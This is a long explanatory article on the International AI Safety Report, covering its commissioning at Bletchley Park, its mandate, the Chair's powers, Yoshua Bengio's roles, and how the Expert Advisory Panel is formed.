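# The International AI Safety Report: origins, mandate and governance

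## What the report is and who takes part in making it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on artificial intelligence, written for governments. It covers what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage them. The countries represented at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 agreed to support the report, and the UK government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, has chaired every edition published through February 2026. The report was called the "State of the Science" Report in 2023 and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024. It took its present name with the first full edition, in January 2025.

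The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for making the report. Each edition is to be a synthesis of scientific literature. The writers run no experiments; they read what other people have published, assess its quality, and record where experts agree and where and why they disagree. Because the field moves quickly, they may cite work that no journal has reviewed, but only if the source is of high quality. Bengio (2024) wrote in a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the interim edition's citations alone ran to 40 pages.

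The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), mostly synthesises other people's findings, but it also adds capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios developed with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Bengio's foreword accurately calls these additions "new research", though they are informed guesses about the future rather than tests of AI models.

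The report does not make policy recommendations. Its rules forbid them, and Bengio wrote that the interim edition made none "as requested". For example, in the 2026 section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. They also write that open release brings real research and commercial benefits, particularly to people with few resources. They leave it to governments to decide whether to restrict such releases.

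That kind of neutrality still leaves plenty of room for judgement, because someone has to choose which risks to cover. The 2026 edition concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition will come away with a different idea of what might go wrong with AI than one who reads only the 2025 edition. So it matters a good deal who makes these choices, even though the report makes no recommendations.

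### General-purpose AI and frontier AI

The report's subject since 2024 has been general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for a specific task, such as playing chess or sorting photographs of animals by species. A model is the trained program at the core of a system, and the system adds whatever makes the model usable, such as a chat window. Chatbots are the obvious example of general-purpose AI, but Bengio and colleagues also count image generators, models that control robots, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. They include models like AlphaFold 3 because researchers can adapt them to many other tasks, from predicting how proteins interact to designing new peptides.

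"Frontier" AI is a looser term that comes from the summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model at the frontier in November 2023 may therefore be far behind it by 2026, even if the model itself has not changed. The declaration also includes narrow AI that could cause comparable harm, whereas the report covers only general-purpose AI.

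### The five parties and the path of a draft

Five parties make the report.

- The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and the last word on its scope, its writers and its wording.
- The writing group, researchers whom the Chair appoints, drafts the text, and since 2025 lead writers and chapter leads have directed it.
- The senior advisers, established researchers whom the Chair also appoints, guide the writers and review drafts.
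- The Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel), whose members governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate, advises the Chair on drafts.
- The Secretariat, a staff working mainly inside a UK government institute, runs the process, from recruiting writers to convening the Panel and keeping the work on time.

Senior advisers and Panel members both read drafts and comment on them. The Chair chooses the senior advisers, while the rules let whoever holds the right to nominate choose the Panel members. A nominee need not be a government official. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 includes Canada's chief science adviser, but also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony.

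In the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair described the edition as the work of more than 100 expert authors. The edition's introduction also puts the writing team at over 100 people, but its account of the process describes a team of "over 30 members". The contributor list supports the smaller figure for those who wrote the text, with 33 names from the lead writers down. Most of the others advised. There were 24 senior advisers, and the edition lists 29 countries and three international organisations represented on the Panel. With the writers and the Chair, that comes to about 90 people, so the larger figure presumably includes some outside reviewers too.

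The writing group produces early drafts, and outside specialists in each subject read them. The writers then prepare a consolidated draft for the Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. In 2026 those reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from 30 civil society organisations. The Secretariat collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The writers and the Chair consider all the feedback and, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "incorporate it where appropriate".

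Under the UK government's 2024 rules, written for the first two publications, the Panel receives a near-final version as a last step. A member who still disagrees may have a differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix, but the Chair's wording then stands. The rules do not provide for a vote or allow any government to delete a sentence.

### DSIT, AISI and Mila

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the report and awarded the contracts for it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that mainly does research, houses the Secretariat. In a minister's written answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025) said that the government had set up AISI to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

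AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and documents from before 14 February 2025 use that name. On that day, shortly after the Paris summit, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government emphasised dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nonetheless said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. A year later, the 2026 edition of the report, whose Secretariat is in the same institute, dropped bias from its scope. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement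 other assessments, and the edition does not link it to the renaming.

DSIT, the ministry that commissioned the report, no longer exists. The government scrapped it after Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of July 2026, divides DSIT's functions among other departments. It also moves AISI, which houses the report's Secretariat, to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, but it contains nothing about the report itself. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments, for example in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

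Mila is an AI research institute in Quebec. DSIT contracted it to recruit and pay people who produce the report, and the 2026 edition lists five Mila staff in the Secretariat alongside nine from AISI. Bengio founded Mila, and *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (Mila, 2025) lists him as its scientific director when the first full edition came out. By February 2026 he was its scientific adviser and led LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Some of the people who support Bengio as Chair therefore work for an institute he founded. This is relevant to the report's independence, though it is not evidence of anything improper.

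### The summits

A series of international AI summits has set the report's rhythm, and since the first of them each has had an edition to discuss.

- Bletchley Park, November 2023 (the AI Safety Summit): the participating countries agreed to support the report.
- Seoul, May 2024 (the AI Seoul Summit): Bengio presented the interim edition.
- Paris, February 2025 (the AI Action Summit): the first full edition was ready, having come out in January.
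- New Delhi, February 2026 (the India AI Impact Summit): the second full edition came out earlier the same month.

Only the first summit had "safety" in its title. The report has kept the word.

### A scientific assessment for governments

Officials who make decisions about AI cannot read thousands of technical papers, and the papers disagree. In a scientific assessment, a group of experts reads the research for these officials and explains which conclusions it supports and how strongly. An international assessment can also help countries with different interests argue from the same facts, even if they never agree on what to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank on international affairs, drew this lesson from climate change, where a shared understanding of the science seemed to be an important first step towards acting together.

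The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, produces the climate version of such an assessment, and both Bengio and Mila name it as the AI report's inspiration. The two differ in how they are approved. In the IPCC, governments and scientists go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it, and governments then accept the full report without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024). De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argue that this gives member states a sense of owning the content. Governments do not approve the text of the AI report, so its Chair can finish it without negotiating every sentence. But they also have less of a stake in the result, and the 2026 disclaimer says that the report does not necessarily represent their views.

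The United Nations now has a body with a similar job, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. According to Mila, its first report was presented to governments in Geneva in July 2026, and it will report annually. It is separate from the Expert Advisory Panel described above, to which the UN nominates a member. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has a narrower scope partly to complement the UN panel's work on the broader effects of AI.

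### Questions to ask of the process

To understand how an assessment like the International AI Safety Report works, it is more useful to start with who asked for it than with the names on the cover, because whoever asks usually frames the question. A long list of contributors may hide a single person with the final say, though this report's rules openly give one person that power. Who is consulted is a separate question, as is whether the people in charge must answer objections or may simply note them. Funding matters even if it comes with no instructions, since a funder can influence a project merely by being hard to replace.

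In its 2024 rules, the UK government does not say who can discontinue the report. On its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the government says it has agreed to provide the Secretariat until the participating countries settle on "a suitable long-term international home". On that page, it gives no date for this or explanation of what happens if they never find one.

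## Obtaining the mandate at Bletchley Park

The report's mandate is a short statement that the UK government published on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. By then the idea had been circulating for at least two weeks and had changed in that time.

### The proposal before the summit

An early public mention of the proposal appeared on 19 October in the Bloomberg story *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). The story described papers that the UK had sent to the summit's invited guests. In one, the UK proposed that academics from different countries compile an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. They would summarise existing research, and each country at the summit would nominate its own experts.

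On the same day, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, publicly argued for something similar in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They wanted computer scientists and researchers to lead the new body, rather than diplomats or political appointees. It would do no research of its own and propose no policies, since either would give it interests to defend.

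Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced his proposal on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. He argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that governments had no shared understanding of the risks of AI and could not work together on them without one. He would therefore propose "a truly global expert panel" to publish a State of AI Science report. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members. He named the IPCC as the inspiration.

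*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) came out the next day with a more ambitious design. It called for a new organisation that would regularly evaluate the state of AI and have stable funding, so that its analysis would be completely independent. Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, co-wrote it, so people with ties to the AI industry helped to design a panel that would assess the industry's products. The Carnegie Endowment published the proposal. Its president at the time, Cuéllar (2023), wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that Carnegie staff had worked with the UK behind the scenes and had been among the first to argue for an international panel. The UK therefore presumably knew the bigger design well, and chose to start with a report instead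 of an organisation.

### The Bletchley Declaration

In the declaration of 1 November, the countries put "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of frontier AI risks on their common agenda, along with keeping that understanding up to date as capabilities increase. The UK would rely on this purpose a day later, although the declaration mentions neither a report nor a panel. The countries also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, according to the UK government's published text.

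A shared review of the literature is a natural way to pursue that aim, but the countries could also have tested models jointly or worked through an existing body, such as the OECD. So the declaration alone did not commit anyone to the report. That commitment came in the following day's statement.

### What the statement of 2 November contains

The full title of the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) ends with "Statement by the Chair". "Chair" here means the UK, which chaired the summit, not Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day, makes this explicit. But in the last sentence of the statement, where the UK promises a secretariat "to support the Chair and Expert Panel", "Chair" means Bengio.

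In the first sentence, the UK announces that the participating countries will "support the development" of an "international, independent and inclusive" report on what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it might be. This support is the only new thing the other countries agree to in the document. The UK does not define "support", so a government could keep its word by nominating an expert or commenting on a draft, and arguably just by not obstructing the report. Nobody agreed to pay for the report or accept its findings.

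The UK did the rest itself. It had already, "as host of the AI Safety Summit", commissioned Bengio, and it would set up the Secretariat. In the announcement by his institute, Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said he was honoured "to have been appointed by the UK Government". A UK government press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), reported that the countries had agreed to support Bengio as the report's leader, but the UK had already chosen him.

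Bengio would work with leading AI academics, "an appropriate number of individuals with the necessary variety of expertise", which is a broad criterion. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives from the countries at the summit and "other partner countries", would advise. The role of the governments' experts was the biggest change to the plan since October. In the papers that Bloomberg saw, experts nominated by governments were to compile the report, and in Sunak's speech at the Royal Society they were to publish it. In the statement they only advise, while academics write the report under a chair whom the UK picked. The UK gave no public reason for the change. It fits Suleyman and Schmidt's argument for keeping political appointees away from the work, but it also took the drafting away from the other governments' nominees and left the UK's appointee in charge of it.

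The statement gives the report a "narrowly defined scope", covering the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. This excludes the benefits of AI and most of the AI systems that people were already using. Delegates at the summit had not agreed that this was the right emphasis. According to Cuéllar, some urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs, while others cared most about getting the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The statement nonetheless limited the report to frontier models, at least for the time being. The writers were to summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research.

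The report was also to make no "policy or regulatory recommendations". The UK explained only that it would inform policy instead. Sunak had said on 26 October that it made little sense to write laws for something people did not yet fully understand. There was probably a diplomatic reason too. The countries had accepted in the declaration that their approaches to regulation might differ, and a government can more easily support a report that will not recommend changes to its laws. When the University of Oxford (2023) collected reactions to the summit from its own experts, one asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate when they already knew about many of the harms. This expert agreed that more research was needed, but said that frontier AI should not become an excuse for leaving today's systems alone. The criticism was of the summit as a whole, but it applies with some force to a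 report without recommendations, because a minister who would rather not act can say that scientists are still studying the problem.

Finally, the UK promised one report, to come out "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit". The promise leaves out the word "annual", which was in the October papers, and whether the mandate covers a series is a question for a later section. The deadline was also unclear, since South Korea had agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France to host the next full one after a year.

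### Sunak's account of the agreement

Sunak described the result more generously in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said "the whole international community" had agreed to his global expert panel. He added that, with the support of the UN Secretary-General, "every country has committed to nominate ...", and that Bengio would chair "the inaugural report".

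The statement supports the part about Bengio. It also shows that the countries at the summit backed a report and that the Panel would have representatives from them, but it does not contain a commitment to nominate anyone. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, had chaired a meeting of ministers on the subject that day, and the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that countries "should nominate representatives" to the Panel, which is a request. Every minister in the room may have promised to comply, but if so, the UK did not publish the promises. "Inaugural" likewise implies more reports to come, while the statement provides for only one. Nor was the whole international community at the summit, since about 160 members of the United Nations were absent.

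The claim about the UN is harder to judge. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, did speak about the report at Bletchley Park. In *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said it was "proposed by the United Kingdom" and could "play an important role in informing" the work of an advisory body on AI that he had just set up. Sunak and Guterres also met in private that day. The UK government's account, *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), describes the report as "driven by the UK". The UN's account, *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November*, mentions Gaza and Ukraine as topics of the meeting, but not the report.

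So Guterres was friendly to the report, and if that is all Sunak meant by support, he was right. But Guterres did not commission the report, endorse the Panel or promise to nominate anyone to it. The Independent reported that "a UN-backed global panel" would put the report together, but it was wrong about who would write it and overstated the UN's backing.

### Counting the participants

The statement lists 29 countries and the European Union. The EU counts among "the countries represented" because a note at the end extends "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers. The UN and the OECD also had places at the summit but are not on the list.

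Most other accounts give 28 countries and the EU. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's press release about the declaration, gives the same number, which matches the list under the declaration itself. The two lists differ only in that Mexico is on the statement of 2 November but not on the declaration of 1 November. The UK has not explained why. Mexico may have joined the talks late, or the earlier list may contain a mistake.

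Many writers have since used the declaration's lower number for the report. For example, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) says that the UK commissioned the report with support from 28 countries and the EU. The count is 28 for the declaration and 29 for the report, including the UK in both.

A third list, the guest list of 31 October in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides the host. It includes New Zealand but not Chile or Mexico. New Zealand is on neither of the November lists and joined the declaration only in October 2024.

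### What kind of mandate this is

The statement is a political announcement by the host of a meeting, not a treaty, and it creates no legal duties. It has no budget, no rules on who may join or leave, and no procedure for changing its terms. The UK published no record of a vote, and its descriptions of what the other countries did vary in strength. In the statement, they "agreed to support" the report. In the Chair's Summary, they also "welcomed the UK's initiative", and ministers were "pleased to commit to working together" on it. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which records the government's report to Parliament a week later, describes the countries as welcoming a UK initiative, which is probably the most accurate of the three descriptions.

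The obvious alternative was the United Nations, whose own effort began at almost the same time. Guterres launched his advisory body on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Sunak gave his speech at the Royal Society the same day. The advisory body later recommended a scientific panel, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a text that included the idea. Costa Rica and Spain then led what The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process" of negotiation, and the UN passed the resolution creating the panel in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed the members. They first met after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges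 Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. By then Bengio's team had published an interim edition and two full ones.

A head start like that matters a lot in a field that moves as fast as AI, and people saw this at the time. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, said in the University of Oxford's collection that the report could play a role like the IPCC's, and that a key to success would be producing findings faster than the IPCC does. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) also favoured something like the IPCC, but noted that critics had long complained that the IPCC was slow.

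The other big advantage was that both the United States and China were on the list. Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. It probably helped that the text required so little of either country. It is less clear how closely China was involved on the second day. The National's preview, *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not name China among the governments expected at Sunak's small session, though the newspaper did not present its list as complete, and Donelan's meeting with other ministers was separate.

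The first drawback of this speed was that the UK decided who attended. The organisers wanted a small summit. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that it would invite "a small number of countries" and others who had already thought about the subject. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, gave more practical reasons in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), saying that the venue was small and the meeting was meant to be tightly focused. This was a sensible way to plan a two-day conference, but the statement then gave seats on the Panel to the countries that had attended, so the guest list became close to a membership rule. Other "partner countries" could join, but the UK did not say how a country becomes one.

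The list extended beyond rich countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary written just after the summit, called it remarkable for including countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Rwanda, but found few people from the Global South among the non-government guests. Only three of the 29 countries are African. Pouget and colleagues later listed the small, largely high-income membership as one of the report's limitations, but accepted that such compromises were inevitable in something so new and urgent. At the summit, Guterres had argued for the UN's approach, saying that universality means that "one country or group of countries cannot dominate".

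The second drawback is dependence on the host. The UK promised a Secretariat without saying for how long or with how much money, and no other country promised to take over if it stopped. Finding a permanent host has been a problem ever since. Cuéllar hoped in November 2023 that the panel would be a first step towards a permanent organisation, but the statement sets out no further steps. If the arrangement failed, it might do so quietly, because governments could let it lapse without breaking an agreement. A government that lost interest could leave its seat on the Panel empty, and a British government that lost interest could let a summit go by without a new edition.

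## Appointing the Chair and fixing who decides what

By the end of the Bletchley Park summit, the UK had chosen Bengio as Chair and promised a Panel, but it had not published any rules for how they would work together. It published them on 1 February 2024, when Michelle Donelan visited Bengio at Mila in Montréal. The UK government's press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, cites the IPCC and similar bodies as the inspiration for the rules.

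The principles and procedures set out, in 33 numbered paragraphs, the report's purpose, the standards it should meet and the powers of each party. The government wrote them for a short project, and most of them cover only the first two publications.

### Objectives and principles

The report's main objective is to build a shared, up-to-date scientific understanding of the safety of advanced AI. The writers are to summarise the literature and assess what the UK government calls "the scientific basis of current discussions", which means checking claims made in public debates about AI.

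There are nine principles, several of which are about handling evidence honestly. Few people would dispute that the writers should weigh evidence impartially and admit its limitations.

Other principles leave more room for argument. The process should be open, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", but it is unclear which government this means or who decides when the exception applies. Reports should aim to be comprehensive only about the AI systems in scope, which the Chair decides. The process should include experts with a breadth of views. An edition could do this and still leave out a minority opinion, which is presumably why stating disagreement is a separate principle.

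Eight of the nine principles describe what a report or its makers "should" do. The ninth is firmer, stating that reports "will be neutral on policy issues" and will not make recommendations. Neutrality is harder to achieve than avoiding recommendations, because writers can recommend nothing and still select evidence that makes one policy look like the only sensible choice.

Contributors should also be open about their interests and their sources. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), does this well for sources. Its reference list has an asterisk beside anything that an AI company published and beside preprints with at least half their authors at AI companies. The editions are less informative about contributors' interests. They give each contributor's affiliation, and sometimes a change of job, such as a senior adviser's move to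 Meta. But no edition has a section for declarations of interest in its table of contents, so readers learn little about who funds the contributors or what shares they own.

### Who advises and who decides

This is how the 2024 rules divide the main decisions.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Panel and the Secretariat | The Chair |
| Writing group | The Panel and the Secretariat | The Chair |
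| Senior advisers | The Secretariat | The Chair |
| Wording | The Panel, the senior advisers and the Secretariat | The Chair |
| Panel membership | The Secretariat, which works with governments to form the Panel | The governments and the UN, by nominating members |
| Administration | Nobody specified | The Secretariat |

The Secretariat appears in every row because its duties include advising the Chair "in all their duties". It also advises on making the report suitable for policy readers. The Chair is free to ignore this advice, but it could matter quite a bit because many officials will read only the summary, and the Secretariat's staff mostly work for the government that commissioned the report.

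People involved in the report have sometimes described the other governments' role as larger than the rules make it. On the day the rules came out, Bengio said that the countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". Under the rules, their nominees only comment on drafts. The UK government says on a web page about the report that the Panel oversaw the work, but the rules give that job to the Chair.

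A single Chair can settle disagreements quickly, and Bengio's team had about six months to get from commission to publication. The drawback is that nobody else in the process can reverse a bad decision by the Chair about scope or writers. The UK could have spread these powers more widely, for example by appointing two chairs, as the UN's scientific panel has.

The rules do not specify who appoints the Chair, how long the Chair serves, who could dismiss the Chair, or who would take over if the Chair fell ill during an edition. The UK made the first appointment, so presumably it would make the next one too.

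The rules also omit the word "independent", although the UK had used it in the mandate. They protect the writers indirectly, by giving no government a decision over the text. Bengio wrote more explicitly in the interim edition's foreword that the UK had agreed that the scientists "should have complete independence". The government, however, kept the copyright.

### Full discretion and ultimate responsibility

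The 2026 edition describes these powers differently. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content". In the disclaimer, the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but it "does not necessarily represent" his views. These statements seem at first to conflict with the rule that the Chair has the final say on wording.

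The statements are compatible if "full discretion" means that nobody outside the team could dictate the text. Bengio leads the team, so he can settle its internal disagreements while it remains independent of governments and companies. The statements are also compatible if he could have overruled the writers but rarely or never did. They would contradict each other only if the writers could outvote him, and nothing in the rules or the editions suggests that they could.

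The interim edition, which the 2024 rules clearly covered, already said that its experts, under the Chair's leadership, "collectively had full discretion", so the two descriptions have coexisted from the start.

The disclaimer is easier to defend. A person can be responsible for a text without agreeing with all of it, as the editor of an encyclopedia is. The interim edition, for example, reports that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. An honest editor has to report both opinions, whatever their own view.

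The earlier disclaimers went too far, though. In 2024 and 2025 they stated flatly that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair". Yet the 2025 edition includes a Chair's note that Bengio wrote in the first person. Work on the report ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard programming and reasoning problems. Bengio wrote that many experts, "including myself", had thought until recently that one of these tests was out of reach. He concluded that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up. These were plainly his views, and the 2026 disclaimer allows for them by adding the word "necessarily".

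The note also shows why it helps to have one person in charge. Without the note, the 2025 edition would have been out of date the day it came out. Bengio added that there was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the real world. His warning proved right a year later, when he and his colleagues reported that capabilities had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation.

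Outsiders still cannot tell how often Bengio has overruled his writers. If he did it often and on important points, the first public sign would probably be a writer resigning or asking him to remove their name.

### Whether the rules still apply

The 2024 rules call for a review and an update "ahead of publication of further reports", but don't say who should do it. The paragraphs on who decides what apply only to "the first two iterations of the first report", which came out in May 2024 and January 2025. The 2026 edition is the second report, so it should have had revised rules.

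There is no public sign that the rules have changed. The UK government's web page for them lists only one update, a new list of Panel members in July 2025. Officials may have decided that the old rules were adequate, or they may have revised them privately, which would be hard to reconcile with the principle of openness.

In practice, work on the 2026 edition seems to have continued under the 2024 rules. Its disclaimer describes the Chair as having overseen the report "from beginning to end", a phrase from the 2024 text, and the Panel still advises him. But by 2026 the work also involved chapter leads, two advisers to the Chair for the planning phase, an OECD nominee on the Panel, and draft reviews by companies and civil society groups, none of which the 2024 rules provide for.

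The expiry of the old rules makes little difference day to day, but it could matter in a dispute. A Panel member who wanted to print a differing view in the 2026 edition would have been relying on a rule that had technically expired a year earlier, as would Bengio if he had insisted on the final say. A one-line notice extending the rules would have removed the doubt.

### How Bengio became Chair, and for how long

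There is no public sign that the UK held an open call or a vote, or drew up a shortlist, before it commissioned Bengio. Bengio has written that he was "given the responsibility to chair" the report under an international mandate, following "a resolution taken by 30 countries", which makes the process sound more collective than it was.

The UK could have let the participating countries elect the Chair, as the IPCC's member governments do. An election would have given the other governments a stake in the Chair, but it might have taken much of the time available for the interim edition. Bengio was also an easy choice to defend. The UK has pointed to his Turing Award and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a UK government press release of 29 January 2025, called him the most cited computer scientist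 in the world.

The original mandate covered one report, so Bengio's commission presumably ended with the edition published that day. The government extended it in the same press release's notes for editors, stating that he "will continue acting as chair for 2025". It did not explain who had decided this or whether the other countries had any say.

Taken literally, the extension ran out a month before the 2026 edition appeared on 3 February, with Bengio as Chair. Letting him finish a report that was nearly done was sensible. But the UK does not appear to have announced a chair for any later edition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the post is filled.

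### Bengio's other roles

Besides his ties to Mila, Bengio has several other positions that bear on the report. In June 2025, while the second edition was being planned, he founded LawZero. AAP's November 2025 press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, lists him as its scientific director. LawZero is trying to build AI that makes predictions about the world without having goals of its own or acting independently. Because the report compares ways of managing AI risks, it may have to assess that kind of research, and its Chair has a professional interest in the result.

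He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him as warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that if one organisation led both a UN report and a separate report on the risks of advanced AI, the second could lose speed, focus and independence. Different organisations are responsible for the two reports, but the reports share a chair. If they reach the same conclusion, that is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, though a minister may count it as such.

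Bengio campaigns publicly for action on AI risk. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, called for governments to license frontier AI and require its developers to carry liability insurance, and for developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* argues that uncertainty about the future of AI calls for the precautionary principle, and that people still do not take the extreme risks seriously enough.

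### Whether these roles compromise the report

The report has to be neutral on policy, but Bengio, who has the final say over it as Chair, campaigns for particular policies. Even if he is scrupulous, he may find evidence of catastrophic risk more convincing than a sceptic would, and he chooses the scope, the writers and the senior advisers. The 2026 edition kept loss of control and biological weapons, which fit his public concerns, and dropped bias and copyright. Readers who think AI's everyday harms are the worst might reasonably wonder whether another Chair would have made the same cuts. His campaigning may also hurt the report even if it doesn't affect the text, because a government that dislikes his proposals has an easy excuse to ignore the report's evidence.

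But the choice of topics does not prove much. The mandate had already limited the report to frontier AI, Bengio also chaired the broader 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition still covers jobs and human autonomy.

The procedures offer some protection too. Many other people write and review the drafts, and a Panel member who thinks the text exaggerates a risk can ask to have a differing view printed. Bengio also tries to keep his roles separate. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he argued for an international agreement on AI, speaking as a researcher rather than as Chair. Few readers will keep track of that distinction, but a leading AI scientist with no opinion about the dangers of AI would be hard to find and might not suit the job.

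These safeguards work better on the text of the draft than on the choice of topics and writers. A reviewer can easily object to a paragraph that overstates the evidence for loss of control, but will find it much harder to notice a missing topic or a writer who was never invited. The Chair has the final say on both topics and writers. The Panel, whose members he does not choose, can object to such omissions but cannot overrule him.

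The closest published criticism concerns the UN panel, not this report. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the panel's preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Three high-income governments and a private fund with origins in technology wealth support the panel. The article contrasted the panel's practice with the declarations of interest standard on other scientific committees. For example, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, and the World Health Organization has committee members disclose their interests before meetings and reports.

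Bengio and Ressa have defended the UN report on other grounds. According to Mila, its authors serve in a personal capacity, and the co-chairs left out policy recommendations to keep the report evidence-based and avoid politicising it. This is a reasonable defence of the text, but it does not address a complaint about money and interests.

The point about declarations also applies to the International AI Safety Report, because its own principles include openness about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition lists LawZero and Mila beside Bengio's name, which is a start. A short public declaration from the Chair, the lead writers and the senior advisers could also cover funding, shareholdings and paid advice, without changing who decides what.

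## Forming the Expert Advisory Panel

The Expert Advisory Panel is the only part of the process in which governments other than the UK have their own seats, so its membership is the best public evidence of which governments take part and how much effort they put in.

### How a country fills its seat

The UK government's 2024 rules give one seat on the Panel to each nation present at the Bletchley Park summit and one to the United Nations. Each government nominates someone, and the Secretariat works with the governments to form the Panel and convenes its meetings. The rules set no term of office and no qualifications, so nominees need not be technical experts. They also do not let the Chair reject nominees, since "participation in the panel is determined by nominations from nations".

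The rules give seats to nations "present" at the summit, but the UK government's later membership list refers to nations "invited" to it. This difference helps explain who is on the Panel. New Zealand was on the guest list but not among the 29 countries that agreed to support the report, while Chile and Mexico were among the 29 but not on the guest list. All three have seats, so the UK seems to have combined the two lists, which gives 30 countries.

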